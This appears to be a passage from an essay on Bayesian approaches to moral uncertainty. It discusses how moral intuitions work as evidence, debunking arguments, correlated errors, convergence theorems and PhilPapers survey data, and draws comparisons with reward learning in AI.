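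Testimony raises the same question. If a friend whom Alice considers wise tells her that it is wrong to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, her credence in Kantian ethics should rise and her credence in utilitarianism should fall. How far depends on how often the friend is right. Alice can check a meteorologist's forecasts against the weather, but she can check the friend's moral judgements only if she already knows some moral facts. In practice she will judge the friend's wisdom partly by her own moral views, so a committed utilitarian might choose different advisers.

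Vallinder also suggests that moral theories have something like a track record. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, argued for freedom of expression, equal rights for women, animal rights and the decriminalization of homosexual acts, and against the death penalty. Immanuel Kant condemned homosexuality, held that husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects, and thought it permissible to kill children born outside marriage. Most people today would say Bentham was right on most of these questions and Kant was wrong. If their theories led them to these conclusions, the record favours utilitarianism.

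This comparison uses present-day opinion as its observations, so the error model has to include how reliable that opinion is. Vallinder offers the example only to show that such a test is possible. Kant may have been more sensitive to the spirit of his time than Bentham was, which would be a fact about the two men rather than their theories. Utilitarianism also has other implications that most people today find unpalatable. And if utilitarian writers helped bring about the modern consensus, its agreement with Bentham is weaker evidence than it looks.

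The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that even ordinary observations can count against a moral belief. *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?* (Ballivian, 2020) discusses one of her cases, in which a man called Ted thinks interracial marriage is wrong and therefore expects it to lead to divorce and unhappiness. He does not think that these consequences make it wrong. When interracial marriages turn out to be as stable as any others, it seems reasonable for him to become less sure that they are wrong.

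The observation counts against Ted's moral belief only because he also believes that wrongful marriages tend to end badly. McGrath replies that scientific theories need background assumptions too. Ballivian suspects that Ted's case is different, because a principle linking the observation to the moral conclusion seems to account for all of the observation's force as evidence, and doubts that scientific hypotheses depend on such principles. McGrath's view is more convincing, since medical diagnoses also depend on background assumptions.

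The important difference is that nobody can check a moral theory by holding the moral truth fixed and counting the intuitions that follow. A laboratory can run a blood test on patients who certainly have a disease and count the positive results. Bobu and colleagues could do something similar with their robot arm, because they told the participants what to want and then looked at what the robot inferred.

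### A theorem about shifting weights

A draft by Hänni and Popper puts Beckstead's proposal into mathematical form by adapting a result about machines that serve several people. A machine's policy is Pareto optimal for its owners if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) starts from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the owners agree on how probable the outcomes of every policy are, a Pareto optimal machine maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. If the owners disagree, Desai and colleagues show that the weights should shift over time towards the owner whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) contains an earlier version of this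 result.

The shift works like a bet. Suppose one owner expects rain and the other expects sunshine. Each will gladly give up some control of the machine in the weather they think unlikely in return for more control in the weather they expect.

Hänni and Popper replace the owners with moral theories and the weather with moral intuitions. Suppose a person has considered r moral propositions and received the intuitions b₁ to bᵣ, each of which classes a proposition as true or false. A policy is Pareto optimal for the theories if and only if there are starting weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that each choice of action a maximizes

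Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(b₁, …, bᵣ) × Eᵢ(uᵢ | h, a)

The sum runs over the theories. Pᵢ(b₁, …, bᵣ) is the probability that theory i, together with its error model, assigns to the whole series of intuitions. Eᵢ(uᵢ | h, a) is the expected choiceworthiness, according to theory i, of taking action a after history h. If the starting weights are the person's initial credences, the first two factors are a prior and a likelihood. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness while updating by Bayes' rule therefore meets the condition.

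One of the draft's examples applies the formula to a diner who has a credence of 0.2 in a theory that counts animal suffering equally with human suffering, and 0.8 in a theory that ignores it. Eating meat scores −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, while a vegetarian meal scores 0 on both. The credence-weighted total is −10 for meat and 0 for the vegetarian meal, so the diner should order the vegetarian meal.

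Now suppose the diner has the intuition that animal suffering does not matter. If both theories have a 10 per cent error rate, the equal-weight theory's weight becomes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the humans-only theory's becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Meat now comes to 5.4, so a single intuition has reversed the decision.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The moral facts never change, whatever anyone does, and each theory treats its own account of them as certain. The ways in which intuition goes wrong do not change either.
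- The theories agree on every empirical matter, including what each action will lead to. They can differ over the moral facts, over how intuition errs and over how choiceworthy outcomes are.
- Intuition is the only channel through which moral facts reach the person. The moral facts and the flaws in the person's intuition together determine its answer to each question.
- Choiceworthiness depends only on the empirical facts about what happens, and the person remembers every observation.

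Because the theories agree on empirical matters, an ordinary observation multiplies all their weights by the same number, so their relative weights stay the same. This excludes some of the evidence that McGrath and Vallinder accept. Ted's discovery about divorce rates could not shift the weights, and a friend's testimony could do so only if it affected the person's own intuitive answers.

The draft's proof also assumes that the answer to a moral question does not depend on earlier empirical observations, but the draft does not finish justifying this. The assumption is doubtful, because someone who has just watched a film shot in a slaughterhouse is surely more likely to have the intuition that animal suffering matters. The more general formula of Desai and colleagues would still apply, but the weights could depend on the film as well as on the intuition.

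Pareto optimality is also a weaker justification for updating than it may seem. It requires only that no alternative policy be better according to one theory without being worse according to another. A policy that gives one theory a starting weight of 1 and always ignores the rest is Pareto optimal, so the theorem does not require anyone to learn from intuitions. And because the shifting weights are the terms of a bet between theories, a large weight shows that a theory has predicted intuitions well, but concluding that the theory is probably true requires a further argument.

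Most importantly for the comparison with reward learning, the probabilities Pᵢ are inputs to the theorem. Hänni and Popper point out that one theory might come with an error rate of 10 per cent and another with 1 per cent, but nothing in the proof says which figure is right. Suppose a person has the intuition that animal suffering does matter. The equal-weight theory, with an error rate of 10 per cent, gives this intuition a probability of 0.9. The force of the evidence then depends on the error model attached to the humans-only theory:

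| Error model attached to the humans-only theory | Probability of the intuition | Likelihood ratio for the equal-weight theory |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitions are wrong 1 per cent of the time | 0.01 | 90 to 1 |
| Intuitions are wrong 10 per cent of the time | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| Evolved sympathy produces this intuition in 90 per cent of people, whether or not it is true | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |

Assuming a higher error rate for moral intuitions protects a theory from those that conflict with it, but also lowers the probability of those that agree. The protection can be much larger than the loss. Raising the error rate from 1 to 10 per cent makes a conflicting intuition ten times as probable under the theory, while the probability of an agreeing one falls only from 0.99 to 0.9. Designers of reward learners usually avoid this problem by applying one Boltzmann formula to every candidate reward. The formula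 may be wrong, but they cannot use it to protect a favourite candidate from the evidence.

### Learning where an intuition came from

The bottom row of the table is a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a moral belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* treats such arguments as corrections to a likelihood ratio. The evidence is that someone has the intuition that a moral claim h is true. Yeo uses intuitions instead of beliefs because treating one's own belief in h as further evidence for h would count the same thing twice.

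Yeo starts from a credence of 0.5 in h and supposes that people have the intuition with probability 0.9 if h is true and 0.1 if h is false. A person who has the intuition should raise their credence in h to 0.9. They then learn something about the intuition's origin.

One kind of story holds that the intuition could easily have been different. Had humans evolved differently, or had an experimenter worded the case another way, people would have judged otherwise although the moral facts were the same. This lowers the rate of true positives. In another kind of story, evolution or culture would have produced the intuition even if h had been false, which raises the rate of false positives. Yeo calculates the effects of both, and of some more extreme cases:

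| What the person learns about the intuition | Probability if h is true | Probability if h is false | Credence in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| It could easily have been different | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| It would probably have arisen anyway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| It is equally probable either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| It tends to point the wrong way | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

Raising the false positive rate weakens the evidence more than lowering the true positive rate by the same amount. For example, raising the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.5 divides the likelihood ratio by 5, while lowering the true positive rate from 0.9 to 0.5 divides it by 1.8. Yeo proves that this holds whenever people treat the intuition as evidence for h.

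The effect of a debunking story also depends on what the person believed before hearing it. Someone who had already allowed for an intuition's evolutionary origins has no reason to change their mind on hearing about them. Someone who had been too dismissive, thinking the intuition almost impossible even if h were true, might have to become more confident in h. Yeo therefore thinks debunkers can show at most that people who trusted the intuition too much should lower their credence by some amount, not that everyone should give up the belief or lower their credence below a particular threshold.

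Some philosophers reply that the story of an intuition's origin can be evidence for the intuition's content. If well-being is good, and evolution favours beliefs that promote survival and hence well-being, then evolved moral beliefs tend somewhat to be true. Yeo's formula can accommodate this if the story raises the credence in h before the intuition is counted as evidence. If it raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.6, a person with the probabilities in the table's third row ends up at 0.73 instead of 0.64. But this reply treats the moral premise that well-being is good as background knowledge, and a debunker may doubt that premise too.

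Different explanations of one intuition can also overlap. Yeo adopts Elizabeth O'Neill's argument that once someone knows how reliable an intuition's immediate psychological cause is, learning how that cause evolved should not change their credence again. Counting the two explanations as separate reasons for doubt would exaggerate the case against the intuition.

Yeo chose 0.5 for convenience and expects empirical research to supply better values. Research can measure how much intuitions vary with culture, upbringing or the wording of a question, but it is harder to see how it could measure the difference between the two probability columns. If, according to the story, the wording of a case determines the intuition whatever the moral truth is, the rate of false positives should change along with the rate of true positives, and the likelihood ratio should be 1 instead of 5. Keeping the ratio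 at 5 requires assuming that the intuition still responds to the truth to some extent, and psychologists cannot test that by comparing people in a world where h is true with people in a world where it is false.

### Whether necessary truths can be uncertain

All of these proposals give moral theories probabilities between 0 and 1. Chappell (2008), in *Evidence, Reasons and Normative Doubts*, objects that this arguably makes no sense. If an act and its circumstances are fully described, whether the act is wrong cannot vary between possible worlds, so a true moral claim about it is necessarily true and follows from any evidence. Chappell also holds that people can in principle discover moral truths by reason alone. The evidence therefore gives every true moral claim a probability of 1, and anyone who remains uncertain is making a mistake in reasoning.

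Bayesians face the same problem with mathematics and logic. The standard rules of probability require logical omniscience, which means a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. A commenter on Chappell's post gave an example in which this ideal doesn't help a person with limited abilities. When somebody presses a button, a machine will calculate two digits of π from an enormously distant, randomly chosen position, and will destroy the world if both are 2. The digits are a matter of necessity, but nobody can work them out in advance. Someone who faces a series of such machines will regret not treating each button as carrying a 1 per cent risk. Chappell granted that the case calls for a somewhat looser standard of reasonableness.

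Beckstead answers the objection with his own mathematical example. In it, people cannot prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but they have an imperfect test for whether a particular function is continuous. If the test is wrong 20 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, they can run it 100 times on one function, get about 80 "continuous" results, and be almost sure that the function is continuous. Whether the function is continuous is a necessary, a priori matter, but the results are still evidence about it because the people's access to it is unreliable.

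This reply seems sufficient, but it establishes only that people can rationally be uncertain about necessary truths. The mathematical example works so smoothly because it includes a failure rate, which mathematicians could estimate by trying the test on functions for which they already have a proof.

There is also a technical problem, because philosophers often represent a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If moral theories are necessarily true or necessarily false, every false theory corresponds to the same empty set, so nobody could have different credences in two false theories. Vallinder instead represents a moral claim as the set of moral theories on which it is true. For example, the claim that lying is impermissible becomes the set of theories that forbid lying.

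He also includes empirical claims by pairing every possible world with every moral theory and spreading credence over the pairs. The probability that Alice feels guilty given utilitarianism is then the share of her credence in utilitarianism that falls on worlds where she feels guilty. So she has a likelihood whenever she has credences of this kind, but it reflects her own opinion about how guilt relates to utilitarianism.

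*Rationality's Fixed Point* (Titelbaum 2015) defends the stricter view that false beliefs about what rationality requires are always rational mistakes. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (Field 2017) argues against this view. Titelbaum's view would apply to Alice's uncertainty only if moral requirements were requirements of rationality, as many Kantians believe.

Even if uncertainty about moral truths is reasonable, it may not follow the rules of probability, which Bayes' rule presupposes. Vallinder assumes that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and examines four arguments that uncertainty about them should follow these rules. One uses a theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected value relative to some set of probabilities. Vallinder finds this argument the least convincing of the four because it implies that people can always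 compare how much is at stake according to different moral theories. Another argument starts from judgements that one claim is more probable than another. It doesn't require people to compare stakes, but they must be able to rank any two moral claims by probability. He suspects that they may reasonably be unable to do so more often in ethics than elsewhere. A person who can't rank two claims might have a range of credences instead of an exact one.

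Dutch book arguments rest on the fact that someone whose credences violate the rules of probability will regard as fair a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Vallinder thinks these arguments can apply to moral claims if the loss only serves to reveal an inconsistency, and if people can rationally evaluate bets in ways that go against their moral convictions. According to accuracy arguments, for any credences that break the rules, there are others that would be closer to the truth whatever the truth turned out to be. Vallinder sees no reason why these arguments would be weaker in ethics than in science.

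There are Dutch book and accuracy arguments for Bayes' rule too. None of these arguments determines which likelihoods people should use. A person who thinks that guilt tracks wrongness and a person who thinks that it tracks upbringing can both follow the rules and still draw opposite conclusions from the same feeling.

### Arguments and thought experiments

Much of what changes people's minds about ethics is argument rather than feelings or reports. In the discussion under Chappell's post, Paul Gowder argued that evidence for an abstract moral claim can only be an argument, and that nobody can say how probable it is that an argument would exist if the claim were true. He was willing to rank moral theories by plausibility, and found utilitarianism more plausible than the view that morality consists of God's commands. But he declined to say that it was much more plausible, let alone by what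 factor.

Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty, replied that moral facts can be evidence for moral theories. If killing one person to save five is wrong, that fact counts against theories on which only consequences matter. An intuition that the killing is wrong is evidence for that fact, and so is indirect evidence for the theories the fact supports.

Gowder's objection also fails to distinguish an argument from people's response to it. An argument's existence may have no useful probability, but careful readers finding it convincing is an ordinary event, and that event may be more probable if the conclusion is true. Estimating its likelihood requires an error model of persuasion that allows for eloquence, fashion and the readers' existing opinions.

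Thought experiments present a different difficulty. In a famous example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a person wakes up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless the two remain connected for nine months. Vallinder points out that someone who has never come across the case has no credence about whether disconnecting the violinist would be permissible, because they have never considered the question. Bayes' rule redistributes credence among claims a person already has in mind, so it does not cover awareness growth, which is what happens when someone meets the case for the first time.

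A reader of Thomson's violinist example usually has an intuition about it almost as soon as they understand it. By the time they could ask how probable that intuition was on each moral theory, they already know what it is. A reward learner does not have this problem, because its designer lists every action the person could take, so each candidate reward gives every possible observation a probability in advance.

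One way to avoid this problem is to treat the steps of a Bayesian update as steps in a justification rather than as changes in credence over time, an interpretation Yeo adopts from Marc Lange. A forecaster defends a credence of 0.8 in rain by starting from a prior that her critics will grant and then adding the barometer reading and other evidence in turn, even if she knew all of it from the start. A philosopher could add the intuition about the violinist in the same way, regardless of when they first had it. But they would then be choosing the likelihoods after seeing the evidence, knowing which choice favoured the theory they were defending.

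## Whether moral evidence adds up to near-certainty

Even if Alice has settled on an error model, so that every intuition has a likelihood on every theory she considers, she may never become nearly certain of one theory. The reward learner in the canteen reached odds of 10,000 to 1 by multiplying twenty modest likelihood ratios. This was valid because the customer's choices were independent given the reward. If Alice's intuitions tend to go wrong together, she cannot multiply their ratios in the same way.

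### Two compasses

Beckstead illustrates the problem with two faulty compasses. The first points north on average, but any reading can be off by up to 90 degrees, with east and west equally likely, and the errors are independent. If all errors in that range are equally likely, a single reading is typically off by about 52 degrees, the average of 100 readings by about 5 degrees, and the average of 10,000 by about half a degree.

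Someone makes the second compass by reading the first one once and setting the second so that its needle wavers around that direction. If that reading was 40 degrees east of north, the average of many readings from the second compass will settle at 40 degrees east. The second compass is better than nothing, because that one reading carried some information. But more readings from it only show more precisely which way its maker set it.

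The second compass makes correlated errors, meaning errors with a shared cause. Beckstead concludes that people whose moral intuitions resemble this compass will have to rely heavily on their priors, even if they have many intuitions.

### Ten intuitions

Suppose two theories disagree about ten cases, and Alice's intuitions favour the first theory in all ten. If each intuition is right 80 per cent of the time, it is four times as likely if the first theory is true (0.8) as if the second is (0.2). If the errors are also independent, the ten intuitions together have a likelihood ratio of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

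Now suppose a single habit of mind, such as an aversion to physical force, produces all ten intuitions. There is an 80 per cent chance that the habit gives the right answer in all ten cases and a 20 per cent chance that it gives the wrong answer in all ten. The probability that all ten intuitions favour the first theory is then 0.8 if that theory is true and 0.2 if the second theory is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1, which is what Alice would have had from one intuition.

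The last column of the table keeps the 20 per cent chance of a shared fault and also gives each intuition a separate 10 per cent chance of a random error.

| Cases, all favouring the first theory | Ratio with independent errors | Ratio with one shared fault | Ratio with a shared fault and random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1 million | 4 | 4.0 |
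| 20 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4.0 |

The second and third cases help a little in the last column because they average out the slips. After that, similar cases add almost nothing.

If Alice starts with even odds and wrongly assumes independence, ten cases make her 99.9999 per cent sure of the first theory when she should be 80 per cent sure, because that theory will be false one time in five. The true theory was on her list from the start, and her mistake lies entirely in the error model. She could not discover this mistake by checking how often single intuitions are right, because they are right 80 per cent of the time in both the second and third columns.

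Beckstead argues that variations on a single counterexample, such as the one about headaches and death, provide essentially no new information, because if one of these judgements is mistaken, the others are probably mistaken for the same reason. This is his reply to anyone who says the variations show that a theory misses a whole section of the data and not just one point. Several different kinds of counterexample are much stronger evidence. If Alice's ten cases fell into five pairs, and each pair had an independent 20 per cent chance of a fault, her ratio would be 4⁵, or about a thousand to one.

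### Whether moral errors have shared causes

Beckstead's main historical evidence is the long list of groups whom people once mistreated with a clear conscience, including slaves, women, children, ethnic minorities and prisoners. Someone in a slave society who was unsure about slavery could have considered case after case and had the same mistaken intuition each time. Beckstead infers that people today probably make similar errors, including on matters where they feel confident. The errors on his list may not be independent of one another. If a general tendency to discount outsiders produced most of them, intuitions about women and intuitions about prisoners partly reflected the same bias.

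Comparing people's intuitions can reveal some shared causes of error. If the moral truth is the same for everyone, two people with opposite intuitions about a case cannot both be right. So if the people who give an unusual answer in one case also tend to give one in another, errors in the two cases probably have a common source. But a survey would not reveal a fault that affects everyone equally, because such a fault produces no differences between people.

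Human choices can share errors too. For example, the user with limited control of a robot arm spilled the coffee in every demonstration. A thousand choices by such a person may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent observations, so reward learning differs from ethics only in degree in this respect.

The difference in degree could still be large. Researchers can tell participants what to want, which has no equivalent in ethics. They can also change the environment, which has only a rough equivalent in ethics. For example, they can move a distant reward closer to someone who plans only a few steps ahead, so that this limitation no longer matters.

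Whether a posterior concentrates depends on the errors the learner assumes people make, so it can concentrate on something false if people actually make different errors. The standard reward learner treats choices as independent, so it will usually become nearly certain of some reward function even if the choices share a bias. Alice will usually become nearly certain of some moral theory if she treats her intuitions as independent, but Bayes' rule doesn't require her to treat them that way.

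### A limit on what intuition can reveal

Hänni and Popper imagine a diner whose intuition is that eating meat for dinner would be wrong. A theory on which animals do not matter might give this intuition a probability of only 0.1, so it loses credence. Later the diner has the same intuition about a late-night snack. On a reasonable error model for the theory, if the diner's intuitions about animals were mistaken at dinner, they will be mistaken at bedtime too, so the theory might now give the intuition a probability of 0.95. If the rival theory also gives it 0.95, the odds between the two theories do not change. Without such an error model, the diner could push the theory's credence as close to zero as they liked by repeatedly asking themselves the same question.

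Hänni and Popper then raise the possibility that intuition can supply only a finite amount of information about morality. They picture the moral truth as a position along independent axes. One axis might run from averaging people's well-being to summing it, another from freedom to order, and another from pleasure to the satisfaction of preferences. They name four axes and suggest there could plausibly be 20 more, but not infinitely many. Intuition would have something like a separate sensor for each axis, any of which could be broken. Once a theory's error model specifies which sensors must be broken if the theory is true, further intuitions stop counting against it. They offer this as a question for further study.

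A finite limit could still be high enough for near-certainty. Suppose two theories differ on all of 24 axes, and each sensor has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If one of the theories is true, intuition will typically favour it on about 19 axes and its rival on 5. The difference of 14 axes gives a ratio of 4¹⁴, or roughly 270 million to one, in favour of the true theory.

Most pairs of theories that philosophers take seriously have more in common than that. Two versions of utilitarianism might differ only over whether to average or sum welfare, and then the evidence could never favor one over the other by more than 4 to 1. So if Hänni and Popper's picture is right, credence might concentrate on a family of similar theories, while the choice within the family would still depend largely on priors. Even the higher figure assumes that the sensors break independently, but a single upbringing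 or culture could damage several at once.

They also ask whether people could get around the limit by inventing ever stranger thought experiments. A new kind of case would help if intuitions about it were still right reasonably often and, when wrong, were wrong for new reasons. Beckstead thinks counterexamples are especially strong when they are very unlike the cases a theory's supporters had in mind and concern matters on which people have firm opinions. Stranger thought experiments will meet the first condition more easily, but people will probably have less firm opinions about them.

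If reliability falls quickly enough, even an endless supply of new cases would not produce near-certainty. Suppose the first kind of case gives a likelihood ratio of 4, the next gives 2, the next about 1.4, and so on, with each ratio the square root of the one before. However many kinds of case people invent, the combined ratio will stay below 16.

Investigating the faults themselves may be more productive. If Alice found good reason to lower the probability of her shared fault from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the ten intuitions she already had would favour the first theory by 99 to 1. But it is easier to show that a habit of mind is unreliable, for instance by finding that it responds to the wording of a question, than to show that it tracks moral truth.

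### When two people have the same evidence

Priors matter much more when evidence is limited. If one person starts with a credence of 0.1 in a theory and another with 0.9, evidence that favours the theory by a million to one brings both above 0.9999, but evidence that favours it by 4 to 1 leaves them at 0.31 and 0.97. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes subjective Bayesians who hold that any coherent prior is permissible. On their view, both people could be fully rational.

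Bayesians often answer this worry about priors with a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it for two people who receive the same endless stream of evidence. The stream must eventually settle every question on which they have credences. The first person must also give zero probability to everything to which the second gives zero, a condition called absolute continuity. The first person will then have a credence of 1 that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their credences on any question will shrink towards zero. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* adds that if absolute continuity holds in both directions, both people will have this credence.

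Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, and they point out that the condition is a poor measure of how far apart two people's credences are. The first person can have a credence of 0.99 in a claim and the second 0.01 without violating it, but they do violate it if the first has a credence of one in a million and the second has zero.

A disagreement about error rates can also violate it. Suppose Alice is certain that intuitions are independently right 80 per cent of the time, and a friend is certain that the figure is 70 per cent. Each gives zero probability to the long-run rate that the other expects. If 80 per cent of a long series of intuitions favour the first theory, both will become nearly certain of that theory, but they will still disagree about how likely the next intuition is to favour it.

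The requirement that evidence settle every question is a more serious obstacle in ethics. Observing people's intuitions can establish what those intuitions are, but not whether utilitarianism is true. Two people could therefore agree completely about which intuitions to expect and still disagree about which theory is right.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, analyse this kind of disagreement. In their simplest model there are two possible states of the world, A and B, and a long series of signals, each of which is either a or b. People are unsure how often each signal occurs in each state. An endless series tells them the exact long-run rate of a, which we can call ρ, and their final odds are then

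odds of A to B = prior odds × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)

Here f_A(ρ) is the probability density a person assigned in advance to the rate ρ, assuming A is true, and f_B(ρ) is the same for B. If the person thought every rate was possible in either state, the ratio is finite. An infinite series of signals is then only as strong as a single observation, as happened with the second compass. If A and B are moral theories and the signals are intuitions, two people with different priors, or different views about how intuition relates to truth, will usually end up with different credences.

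Acemoglu and colleagues also show that disagreement can remain large when each person is almost sure how to read the signals. Suppose one person has a prior of 1/3 in A and another has 2/3. The first is almost sure that signals match the state very close to 80 per cent of the time, and the second is almost sure that they match very close to 79 per cent of the time. Each allows a tiny probability that the signals are uninformative. If the rate of a is 80 per cent, the first person becomes almost certain of A. The second thought that rate extremely unlikely, so they decide that the signals are uninformative and return to their prior of 2/3. Whatever the rate turns out to be, their final credences differ by about a third or more. Beforehand, each was nearly certain that they would learn the truth and that the other would not.

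This second result depends on the exact shape of people's uncertainty. In a standard family of examples, it holds when the probability of surprising rates falls off slowly and fails when it falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution. Even where it holds, the two people's opinions can stay close for a long time before they separate. The result therefore matters less for ethics than the formula does. People have a limited number of moral intuitions and are far from sure how reliable those intuitions are, so their disagreement can last even if their uncertainty doesn't have the shape this result requires.

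Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people can come to doubt the signals themselves, and they defend this assumption with an example. A department chair tells a university president that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in the journal would be good evidence for promoting a candidate, and five would be better. But if the candidate had 2,000 papers there, the president would start to doubt the chair's description of the journal.

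Alice should react similarly to too much agreement among her intuitions. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a hundred all favouring the true theory would be about one in five billion. If a hundred do agree, she should therefore suspect that they have a common source. But if her only error model assumes independence, she will conclude by Bayes' rule that the odds on the first theory have risen by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰.

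A single piece of shared evidence can also drive people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens when the likelihood ratio for a claim is below 1 for the person who is less confident of it and above 1 for the person who is more confident. Suppose two people have credences of 0.4 and 0.6 that an unfamiliar practice is wrong, and both learn that most people find it disgusting. The less confident person thinks this disgust is twice as likely if the practice is harmless as if it is wrong, and the other thinks the reverse. Their credences move to 0.25 and 0.75.

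Nielsen and Stewart cite a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime moved further apart after reading the same conflicting studies. Psychologists have taken such results as evidence of irrationality. Nielsen and Stewart's mathematics shows that moving apart does not by itself prove that the participants reasoned badly, though they may have.

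### Certainty about convergence

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem describes what a person expects to happen. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (the second word is an old term for pride), Belot (2013) objects to how confident Bayesians must be in such expectations. In many problems, they must assign probability 1 to their credences converging on the truth, even when the problem is so hard that failure is the normal result.

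In one of Belot's examples, a person sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it has a property such as eventually repeating the same digit forever. No finite number of digits can settle this. Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. He then considers people who remain open-minded, meaning that further digits could always move their credence above or below one half. For most sequences, by a standard mathematicians use to compare infinite sets, their credence will cross one half infinitely many times, even though each of them must give zero probability to failing in this way.

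Belot makes an exception for problems in which the evidence cannot distinguish between some of the hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands one way up two-thirds of the time, and someone who sees only the results of the tosses wants to know which way it is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but not the type of coin, and a Bayesian can admit this in advance.

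Moral evidence with a possible shared fault belongs with the exception. "The first theory is true and Alice's intuitions are sound" predicts the same ten intuitions as "the second theory is true and her intuitions are reversed", just as a nickel and a dime with the same bias predict the same tosses. If Alice allows for the fault, she can expect to finish at 80 per cent and admit that she may have been misled. If she assumes independent errors, her problem becomes one of finding a coin's bias, and she must be certain, before consulting any intuitions, that enough of them would show her which theory is true.

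Belot's critics have defended Bayesians in two ways. Huttegger (2015) argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that the problem largely goes away if convergence concerns an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations, not an infinite sequence. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's conditions would require extreme prior credences about how often things happen in the long run. They propose that scientific opinions are modest if they respond to new facts in a way that can resolve disputes between rivals.

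The first reply would not help Alice if she had wrongly assumed independence, because she was badly overconfident after only ten cases. If she instead allowed for a shared fault, she might seem immodest by the standard that Cisewski and colleagues propose, since an eleventh case of the same kind would not bring her closer to a rival. But that case would give neither Alice nor her rival a reason to change their mind, and both could still respond to new kinds of case or to evidence about whether the fault exists.

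## Whether moral opinion converges, and on what

The argument that shared faults limit moral evidence is theoretical, and moral opinion may behave differently in practice. If moral evidence accumulated the way evidence from the canteen customer's lunches does, people who have thought about moral theories for decades should be converging on one. Philosophers are a convenient group to check because they answered the same question in two surveys eleven years apart.

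### What philosophers think of the main theories

The first PhilPapers Survey, in 2009, collected the views of 931 professional philosophers from 99 departments. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the second survey in 2020, received 1,785 complete responses, and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023).

The question on normative ethics offered deontology, consequentialism (theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their outcomes) and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. In 2020, 32 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31 per cent consequentialism and 37 per cent virtue ethics. About 15 per cent gave a combined answer. If exactly one of these theories is true, at least 63 per cent of those who answered neither accepted nor leaned towards it, so professional judgement about whole moral theories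 can't be very reliable.

To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers compared similar sets of departments in the two years and followed the people who took both surveys. The table gives the percentage who chose only one theory.

| | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
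| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other, combined or no answer | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |

The last row grew partly because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories. Among people in comparable departments who chose just one theory, the shares went from 38, 35 and 27 per cent to 36, 34 and 29 per cent, slightly closer to an even split. With 648 respondents from these departments in 2020, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Eleven years is also a short time in philosophy, but there is no sign of concentration so far.

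Comparing the same people's answers over time is the better test of whether evidence changes minds, because a department's opinions can shift when older staff retire and younger ones arrive. Bourget and Chalmers found that most swings among the same people were below two percentage points across the 30 questions the surveys shared. The largest was on the trolley problem, which philosophers had discussed for decades. Support for diverting the trolley fell from 75 to 67 per cent. The survey did not record anyone's reasons, so we cannot tell whether these people had met a new argument or followed a change in fashion.

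Selection can also produce agreement without evidence changing anyone's mind. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 per cent endorsed theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists may know better arguments, or religious people may be more likely to choose the subject. Similar self-selection could fill a branch of ethics with people who already shared a view.

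A survey is also weak evidence of each respondent's credences. The headline figures combine "accept" with "lean toward". A profession divided three ways could consist of people who are each nearly certain of one theory, or of people who are all very unsure.

Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. In 2020, 82 per cent thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. Such agreement need not lead to agreement on a theory. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected verdicts and supporting reasons from people and language models on 500 moral cases. The models often matched the majority human verdict but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. If two theories both condemn an act, agreement that it is wrong does not help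 us choose between them, just as the coast-road trips did not help us distinguish a preference for scenery from one for sea air.

### The order of the questions

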